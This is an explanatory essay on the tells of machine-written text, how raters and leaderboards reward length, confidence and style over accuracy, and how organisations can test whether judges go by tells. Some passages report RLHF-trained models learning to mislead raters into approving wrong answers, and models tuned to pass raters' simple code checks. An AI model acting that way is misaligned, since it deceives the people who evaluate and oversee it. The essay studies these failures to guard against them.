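Some signs of machine writing seem to go beyond word choice. The best measured example is the narrative choices that gave machine-written stories away in *StoryScope*. The models wrote tidy plots, while people's stories were more morally ambiguous and moved around more in time. Each company's model also had its own quirks. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* mentions ChatGPT's frequent dream sequences and Gemini's constant descriptions of characters. *StoryScope* shows that models from different companies share structural signs, but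 not that these signs last, because it did not follow one company's models over several years.

There is weaker evidence that a lack of specific detail is a sign of machine-written text. Wang's readers and some of Russell's experts mentioned it when explaining their answers, but nobody appears to have counted specific details across successive models the way Zamaraeva and colleagues counted the phrase "rather than".

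The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, complains that ChatGPT's voice is predictable and upbeat, and that "great endings aren't upbeat". There also seems to be no dated count showing whether newer models still end this way. The Algorithmic Bridge's *10 Signs of AI Writing That 99% of People Miss* claims more broadly that the signs are moving from vocabulary into structure and logic. That is plausible, since a developer or an editor can remove a word more easily than rebuild a plot, but the piece gives no measurements.

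Zhao and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 is a better guide to which signs last from one model to the next. The lasting signs were minor ones, such as punctuation and the absence of typing errors. Both are easy to change and have little to do with the quality of the text.

The fine-tuned passages also don't show whether structure remains a sign of machine-written text. Chakrabarty and colleagues specified what should happen in each passage, and 450 words leave little room for a plot. A fine-tuned model that had to invent a whole story might still make it too tidy, even if every sentence sounded like the author it was imitating.

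## What people reward when they score machine-written work

Chakrabarty's trained writers chose the better-written of two passages, which is a different task from choosing the one a machine wrote. AI companies ask paid raters much the same question about quality and then train their models on the answers, so the next model will tend to produce more of what those raters like.

### How a rating becomes a habit

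The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. People are too slow and expensive to score everything a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

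A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by one point, the chance is 73%. The formula doesn't account for why people preferred A. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the longer one about a quarter of a point higher. The language model can then raise its score by that amount by writing more, which is far easier than getting more facts right.

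*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts that approval. Developers want correct answers but train the language model on the reward model's predictions of approval.

When raters reward a writing habit, it becomes more common in machine-written text, so it can become a sign that a machine wrote the text. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect this happened with "rather than".

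### Confident answers and wrong ones

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of what raters respond to. The researchers took five language models of the time and used hidden instructions to make the answers cautious or authoritative, simple or complex. One group of crowd workers scored the answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer sounded. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves.

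Crowd workers generally missed factual errors, but they missed more in authoritative answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be short, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that tone caused the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, though they knew what they were looking for and admit that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

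In a separate experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues also mixed in answers written for a different request. Workers rightly called these irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the answer first, which then affected their other ratings.

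*From Lists to Emojis*, a later paper, extends this work to lists, links, bold text and emojis, and finds that the models used to predict preferences also give higher scores to text with these features. It also finds that less than 1% of the training examples can be enough to create a strong bias. In a collection of 100,000 comparisons, that is under 1,000, so a few raters who like bullet points and score many comparisons could have a noticeable effect.

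Some organisers try to prevent this through their instructions to raters. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human ratings, state that complex language should in most cases have no direct effect on a rater's preference, and that raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers. The tie-break rule also relies on a surface feature, but it works against the usual bias towards longer answers.

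### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues measured how training a model on human approval (RLHF) affects raters' judgement of its output. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People judged each model's output on 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

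| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are comparable. In the second row, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

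The result for programs suggests that quality signals are not necessarily safer than tells. Raters usually checked a program by trying two or three simple cases, and the training reward imitated them with two simple tests. Passing a test is a real sign that a program works, rather than a tell, but once a model had trained on those few checks, passing them was much weaker evidence that the rest of the program worked.

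In the question task, raters had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). That is very roughly 3,800 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so the raters had to rely on the model's argument. The model may have lacked evidence too, because it was built on Llama 2, which normally takes in only about 4,100 tokens at once. If the relevant paragraph didn't fit within that limit, the model could improve little except its persuasiveness. Both models were also small by the standards of 2024, and even more so by those of 2026. The experiment clearly shows that approval and correctness can diverge under a fairly ordinary training method, but it is poor evidence of how far they diverge in a current chatbot.

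### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

The largest public record of such preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, except that each model gets one score for all its answers.

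In August 2024, some small models ranked suspiciously high. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, describes an attempt to separate the content of the models' answers from their style. The group added four features to the formula: the answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each vote, it took the two answers' values for each feature and divided their difference by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The group then rescaled the results to make the features comparable.

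Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answers were one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of votes instead of 50%. Many models were so close that even this difference moved them a long way in the ranking.

| Model | Plain rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
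|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting affected some of these models' rankings more than one would expect from the coefficients. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the group adjusted only for length, and eight when it adjusted only for formatting. Longer answers also tend to have more headings and lists, so adjusting for length partly adjusts for formatting, and vice versa.

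Voters may be right to prefer a longer answer if it is longer because it shows its reasoning, so the last column does not establish the models' true order. LMSYS makes this point and calls the analysis observational. Measuring how much voters prefer length itself would require an experiment that varied the length of the same answer.

In April 2025 the site extended the adjustment to emojis and tone, which another language model classified. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers, described to the classifier as calm and factual, lost to answers in every other tone except negative. Very negative answers did fairly well, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose.

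That version of Maverick shows how a developer can tune a model to win votes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the publicly released version separately and tightened its policies. Developers can still test several unreleased versions of a model on the site's visitors. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models.

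Ranking sites have kept adding adjustments. LMArena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the version without style control the default for search again, because style affected votes on search answers differently (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). In May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so the site corrects for both. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

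### Checking the facts separately

Since July 2026, Arena has also let visitors switch on a ranking that gives factual accuracy a 25% weight and votes 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) presents this as a more direct response than style control to the worry that people will choose a well-presented answer full of errors.

The company randomly samples comparisons and extracts the individual claims that can be checked on the web. AI search agents then estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one.

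Arena labelled more than two million claims this way. In the text comparisons, answers averaged five claims each, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were spread evenly, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim, so voters had many chances to mark answers down for errors. Yet models' scores from votes had only a weak positive relation to their factual accuracy, and most of the models that voters liked best did worse as accuracy counted for more.

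This is the best recent evidence that, among models people actually use, the preferred ones aren't always the most accurate. But it compares whole models, so it doesn't show that voters overlooked errors in the answers they judged. A voter might notice a small mistake and still prefer the more helpful answer. Arena also describes its fact-checking as very pedantic, which would exaggerate the gap between preference and accuracy if many of the errors were trivial.

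### When complex prose stopped going with good research

Readers of scientific papers could once treat complex writing as some evidence of a good manuscript, presumably because people who could write that way were often careful researchers too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and 28,000 reviewers' reports. They found that the use of language models had reversed this relationship, so that in manuscripts written with a model's help, more complex prose went with lower quality.

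A reviewer who still treats complex sentences as a sign of merit would now judge machine-written papers less accurately than one who ignored the prose altogether. Complex sentences never made a finding true, and they were a useful sign of merit only while they were hard to produce. Signs of merit can therefore go out of date, just as signs that a machine wrote the text can.

The finding relies on indirect measures. Authors seldom declare that they used AI, so researchers have to infer it in a study of this size, and they need a stand-in for merit, such as whether a paper later passes peer review. Authors who rely most on a chatbot may also differ from others in experience or available time, so the reversal doesn't mean that a chatbot makes a given piece of research worse. The cause matters less to a reviewer, because the prose has become a bad guide to merit either way.

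Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's authors, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that a next step is to see whether language models can help pick out the better and more rigorous articles.

Knowing that a machine wrote a paper doesn't reliably show how good it is either, at least in theoretical computer science. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that it is becoming more common for AI to do almost all the work on papers comparable in quality to those at the major conferences. The author's video explanation tests whether the author understands the paper, which a well-written introduction used to suggest. It doesn't test whether the paper is correct, since an author could explain a flawed proof well or a computer-checked proof badly.

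ICLR, a machine-learning conference, says in its 2027 submission policies that much of the rise in submissions comes from papers on which no author is qualified to review. At its 2026 meeting, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Being on the committee is only a rough measure of expertise, since a capable student who has never reviewed would count as unqualified.

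### Marking work down because a machine made it

The raters' mistakes described so far favour machine-written work. Raters can also make the opposite mistake, scoring a text lower only because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a machine wrote it. Researchers measure this by keeping the text the same and changing what raters believe about its author.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own in each style. Then 556 people compared five pairs each and chose the passage that better matched the intended style. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no authors' names, the correct names or swapped names.

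| What readers saw | People chose GPT-4's passage | AI models chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's imitation to the original. True labels lowered the share preferring GPT-4 by about seven percentage points, which removed that preference, and false labels raised it by about six. The gap between true and false labels was 13.7 points, or 0.28 on a scale (Cohen's h) where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

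Some of this effect may come from respect for Queneau, since the human label named the author and the translator, while the other said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The effect persisted when Haverals and Martin used the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested those only on AI models. The design also can't separate a penalty for text labeled as AI from a bonus for text labeled as human, because each pair carried both labels.

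The judgments of the 13 AI models that took the main test shifted by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as people's did. Developers increasingly use models as judges in place of paid raters, and when a model is given a text's source or infers one, it may judge less fairly than the people it replaces. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias in training, partly from human preferences.

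Not every experiment finds a penalty for AI labels. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author given. The labels did not systematically change average ratings, but they did change how much effort readers thought had gone into the story. Readers who inferred more effort enjoyed the story more, even when it was labelled as AI-written. People with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written.

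With roughly 85 people per label, a study like this can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a penalty of the size that Haverals and Martin found. The setting also differed, since each reader saw a single story with no human alternative beside it.

For factual writing, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a random sample of UK adults saw an article, labelled as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether labels lower perceived credibility or quality, and the paper suggests this may be partly because they relied on volunteers. The lower accuracy rating isn't clearly a bias, since readers who know that chatbots invent facts have a fair reason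 to doubt a labelled article they can't check. A label would not, however, give them a reason to rate a passage as a worse imitation of Cockney.

### Raters and detectors

In these experiments a label told people who the author was. Raters usually have to guess, so the effect depends on how well they do it. Russell's four non-experts suspected 57% of GPT-4o's articles and just over half of the human ones. If they had taken seven points off every article they suspected, they would have put GPT-4o at an average disadvantage of less than half a point, while unfairly lowering the scores of many human writers. The experts suspected 93% of GPT-4o's articles and 3% of the human ones, so the same penalty would have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage of about six points. Training people to detect machine-written text could therefore make their scores more biased against it, unless they also learn to ignore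 who or what wrote a text when they score it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

In much of the rating work used to train chatbots, a model wrote both of the answers being compared, so a rater's dislike of machine writing could favor whichever answer looks less machine-made, but not a human author. A rater who learned in 2024 to distrust "delve" might mark down a good answer that used the word and pass a worse one full of newer machine habits. This is a reasonable inference from Russell's second expert, who relied on vocabulary and had trouble with an unfamiliar model, but that expert was asked to judge who wrote the text, not to score it.

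No published study appears to have followed the same raters from one model to the next to see whether their standards kept up with the models. Chakrabarty and colleagues came closest by having the same group of writers judge output from both ordinary and fine-tuned models, but that was a single project with specially made models.

Leaderboard votes give a rough measure of what people reward as a group. The coefficient for length was 0.249 in August 2024, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports 0.238 for April 2025, when many of the models were new. Voters seem to have kept rewarding length about as much as before. However, the later figure also controls for emojis and tone, and different people may have been voting, so the comparison can't show whether any individual voter changed. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 newer conversations from April to July 2025, but the site introduced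 a new interface midway through that period, which further complicates comparison.

Reading a lot of machine-written text may not be enough to make professional raters good at detecting it. A rater who spends the day comparing one model's answer with another's gets plenty of practice at telling models apart, but may seldom see what a person would have written. Russell's editors may have learned to detect machine-written text by reading a lot of it, but they also read and wrote human prose for a living.

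## Testing whether judges have learned quality or tells

Suppose a company wants to hire one of two people to check its chatbot's answers. It tests them on 100 old answers, half of them bad. One phrase, a tell of this chatbot, appears in 80% of the bad answers and 20% of the good ones. The first candidate, the phrase-spotter, rejects every answer with the phrase and accepts the rest. The second, the content-checker, works through each answer and correctly judges 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones.

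The company then updates the generator. Half of the answers are still bad, but the phrase now appears in only 10% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that the phrase-spotter rejects | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Good answers that the phrase-spotter accepts | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Phrase-spotter's accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Content-checker's accuracy | 70% | 70% |

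A test on old answers would favour the phrase-spotter, who after the update accepts 45 of every 50 bad answers.

The company might notice that the phrase-spotter now rejects 10 of every 100 answers, down from 50. Rejection rates are easy to monitor, but a good judge would also reject fewer answers if the update had improved them, so a drop is only a reason to investigate.

The example assumes that the content-checker's job gets no harder. But a new generator may make errors that are harder to find, as Wen's programs did after training, and then a conscientious judge's accuracy falls too. The company therefore needs tests to distinguish whether a judge's accuracy fell because the judge relied on a tell or because the errors became harder to find.

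### A separate score for each generator

An average over several generators can hide the problem. If two-thirds of the test answers came from the old version and one-third from the new one, both candidates would score 70%. Separate scores would show that the phrase-spotter got 80% on the old version and 50% on the new one.

The most informative score comes from a generator the judges have never seen, because they can't have learned its tells. In Russell's study, the expert who missed o1-Pro's articles had caught every article by Claude, so success on one unfamiliar generator doesn't guarantee success on another. Scoring each generator separately matters even more after a course tailored to one generator, since Guo and colleagues tested their training only on the generators it covered.

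A model is no longer unfamiliar once judges have worked on its answers, so the company has to collect and check answers from a new model before its judges start. This may delay the work, and some judges will already have used the model at home. The company could use another company's model instead, but that model may have different tells and make different errors.

### Answers that someone has checked independently

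The company also needs to know which test answers are bad, and it shouldn't rely on other raters' scores to find out. If those raters all went by the phrase, the phrase-spotter would agree with them 100% of the time before and after the update, despite being the worse judge. The content-checker would agree with them 62% of the time before the update and 50% afterwards, assuming the content-checker's mistakes were unrelated to the phrase.

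Better answer keys come from mathematics problems with known solutions, programs the company can run against thorough tests, and factual claims a specialist has looked up. A cheaper method is to insert an error into a correct answer, though inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones a model makes. These methods work best for tasks with checkable answers. A judge who finds mistakes in algebra may not judge legal advice well, so the company would need some specialist-checked answers from each kind of work.

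### Good and bad answers in the same style

Before any update, the company can test whether a judge relies on a tell by matching good and bad answers for style. The test would need equal numbers of four kinds of answer: good with the phrase, good without it, bad with it and bad without it. The phrase-spotter would reject every answer with the phrase and accept the rest, scoring 50%. The content-checker would still score 70%.

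This test also helps explain why accuracy falls on a new generator. If a judge does equally well on matched answers with and without the phrase, the phrase probably did not cause the drop. The judge may have relied on some other tell, or the new errors may be harder to find.

The company can match answers only for tells it knows about, so it needs the unfamiliar generator as well. Somebody must also edit the answers and check that the edits didn't make a good answer wrong or a bad one clearer. Instructing a model to change its style, as Hosking and colleagues did, is quicker than editing by hand but can change the content too.

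### How many judgements a test needs

If a judge gets 80% right on one generator and 65% on another, the difference could be luck. The usual formula for the number of judgements needed from each generator is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a two-sided test), and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. With 0.80 and 0.65, the answer is about 138.

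| Accuracy on the old generator | Accuracy on the new generator | Judgements needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 39 |
| 80% | 65% | 138 |
| 80% | 70% | About 290 |
| 80% | 75% | About 1,090 |

A collapse like the phrase-spotter's is therefore cheap to detect, while a fall of five points is beyond most budgets.

The formula assumes the judgements are independent. To test one person, the company needs 138 different answers from each generator, and the result applies only to that person. To test a whole workforce, it needs more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble one another. A common correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ measures how alike they are. If ρ is 0.05 and each person judges 20 answers, the company needs about 270 judgements per generator, from 14 people. If each person judges 100, it needs about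 820, from nine people. It is usually better to spend money on recruiting more judges than on getting more judgements from each one. This correction applies when different people judge each generator. If the same people judge both, their general ability cancels out and the company may need fewer judgements.

Testers also have to repeat the test after every model change, with new answers and a new key. If developers release models every few months, this becomes ongoing work.

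### Planting test items in ordinary work

People may take more care in a test than in their everyday work. Airports deal with this by planting test items in the work itself. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' real bags. Screeners learn straight away whether they caught the threat, and the airport records their hit rate, the share of planted threats they caught. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

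Planted items can have their own tells. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images containing planted items from one airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained an artefact, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view on a purse. About a third had at least one of these faults. The rate was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

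These figures may exaggerate what screeners notice on the job, because the participants had an hour's introduction to the faults and knew that every image contained a planted threat. Even so, Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners would probably catch a smaller share of real threats than the 88% of planted ones they caught at this airport. They consider the hit rate more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted threats also do well on a certification test.

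A planted chatbot answer could stand out in similar ways, for example by using an older model's phrasing or answering a textbook question when most users ask about their own lives. One remedy would be to take a random sample of answers from the current generator, have specialists check them slowly, and return them to the judges' queue. The sample should include both good and bad answers so the company can count false alarms as well as hits.

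Planting also takes time. If a judge scores 50 answers a day and one in 20 is planted, collecting 138 judgements of planted answers from that person takes about 11 working weeks. The company could plant more, but this might change how people judge. In two laboratory experiments that imitated breast screening, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had people look for targets that appeared in 4% of images. Adding images that always contained a target raised the overall share to 44%. In the experiment with letters as targets, people then searched for 23 seconds before answering "absent", compared with 14 seconds without the extra images. In both experiments, people became more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from other shapes. The comparison is imperfect because two people read each image in the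 condition without planted targets, and only 14 people took part as first readers.

A high rate of planted errors may therefore make judges more suspicious during the test than they are in ordinary work. A low rate is also a problem, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe cite a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the rate of misses. To help, planted items also had to resemble the real targets. Showing people a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If the same is true of text, planting absurd errors would not keep judges alert to subtle ones.

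Short bursts of frequent targets may help more. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that airport screeners caught more banned objects when a set of images contained many of them, and that the improvement carried over to the next set, where they were rare again. But Chen and Howe report that the benefit can wear off within a few dozen images, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts with feedback also raised false alarms in an earlier experiment. All of this research used images, so it is uncertain how far it applies to people who read text.

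### From familiar knives to new ones

Baggage research has also directly tested whether skill transfers to new items. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had 16 young adults search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. Each session had 300 bags, 60 of them with a knife, and people got feedback after every answer. In the first four sessions each person saw the same four knives, though in different bags and at different angles. In the fifth session the researchers switched to four knives of different shapes.

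| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a knife that people stopped | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Bags without a knife that people stopped | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Knives that people recognised once they had looked at them | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Average time to stop a bag with a knife | 1.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.3 s |

People kept about five of the nine points they had gained. Eye-tracking showed that practice had made them better at recognising the knife when they looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. Part of this recognition skill was specific to the four knives they knew.

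McCarley and colleagues conclude that the skill was largely general, but warn that their experiment made transfer easy. All the targets were knives, and people knew that the shapes were about to change. People judging chatbot text seldom get that warning, and a new model's errors may differ from the old model's more than the knives differed from each other.

Other experiments found that familiarity mattered more. In *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (University at Buffalo, 2005), the psychologist J. David Smith reports that people's scores rose while the same targets kept reappearing and dropped sharply when new ones from the same categories replaced them. British airports saw the same pattern when they replaced their planted test images. The screeners had apparently learned the test images more than how to find weapons. *Visual search and the collapse of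 categorization* (2005), also from Smith's group, found that even after intensive training, people detected members of a category at close to chance levels unless the displays were very simple or the category very narrow.

Judges could improve for the same reason if an organisation reuses its test answers. The safest policy is to use each answer once, but this is expensive when a specialist has to check every one. A cheaper policy is to mix some old answers with new ones from the same generator. A judge who does much better on the old answers probably remembers them.

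The screening research also suggests ways to make judges' training depend less on particular examples. McCarley and colleagues recommend making the training targets as varied as possible. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes novices who instead learned to recognise 14 categories of safe item, such as those allowed in cabin bags, and could then search effectively for threats. For a chatbot's judges, the nearest equivalent may be to work out the correct answer before reading the model's. That takes far longer, and nobody appears to have compared it with training on typical errors.

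### When there is no answer key

Nobody can look up whether a research proposal is worth four months of work, so organisations often rely on whether experts agree. But agreement can be misleading. Two judges who only looked for the same telltale phrases would agree on every answer, while two who assessed the content and were each right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on only 58%. Repeating the test after a model update would not expose the judges who rely on phrases, because they would still agree perfectly.

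*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is one of the most careful attempts to get useful labels from experts in this situation. It tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using labels from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

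The table shows how often a researcher choosing between two proposals for the same prompt agreed with the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when researchers were confident, which was in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. In the Czech trial, by contrast, confidence was a bad guide to accuracy among readers who got no feedback, so an organisation should check whether its judges are more accurate when they are confident before filtering by confidence.

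Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The same researcher labelled 38 of these. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time, based on the 85 pairs without ties. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped. For most pairs, no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from different people.

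If the labels and the other researchers were equally accurate and their mistakes unrelated, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. If they shared a bias, they could agree as often but be right much less often. Researchers had instructions to focus on concepts and not "just pick out LLM sounding text". But a 1 on the scoring scale meant a typical idea from a language model and a 5 meant the work of an experienced researcher, which could encourage people to mark down a proposal for sounding machine-made.

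An earlier, informal trial gives slight evidence that experts can mark down weak machine-written proposals without recognising their origin. In December 2025, the team entered two machine-written proposals in a real selection round alongside proposals by human researchers. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

Limited time may also reduce the quality of the labels. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The recorded discussions partly support this concern. In 17% of 129 disagreements, the main cause was that somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% it was that somebody didn't know of earlier work. More time could prevent many of these disagreements, but it would help less with the 23%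 that came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal good.

Using an AI model as the judge would not solve the problem. The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance in a test of this size. One model's stated probabilities shifted by an average of 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

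Even without an answer key, an organisation can test whether style affects its judges' scores by rewriting one proposal in two styles, keeping the content the same, and giving each version to different judges. If average scores differ, the judges are responding to style. This test can reveal a bias, but it can't show that judges who ignore style recognise good research.

Later events can sometimes provide an answer key when none exists at the time of judging. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing who wrote what, the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge who scored proposals mainly on presentation would have missed most of the difference.

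An organisation could record its judges' scores now and compare them with later publications or experimental results. It would have to wait a year or more, by which time the generator would probably have changed. What gets published also depends on fashion and funding, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a bad one. To learn whether its judges reject good ideas, the organisation would have to carry out some of the projects they turned down.
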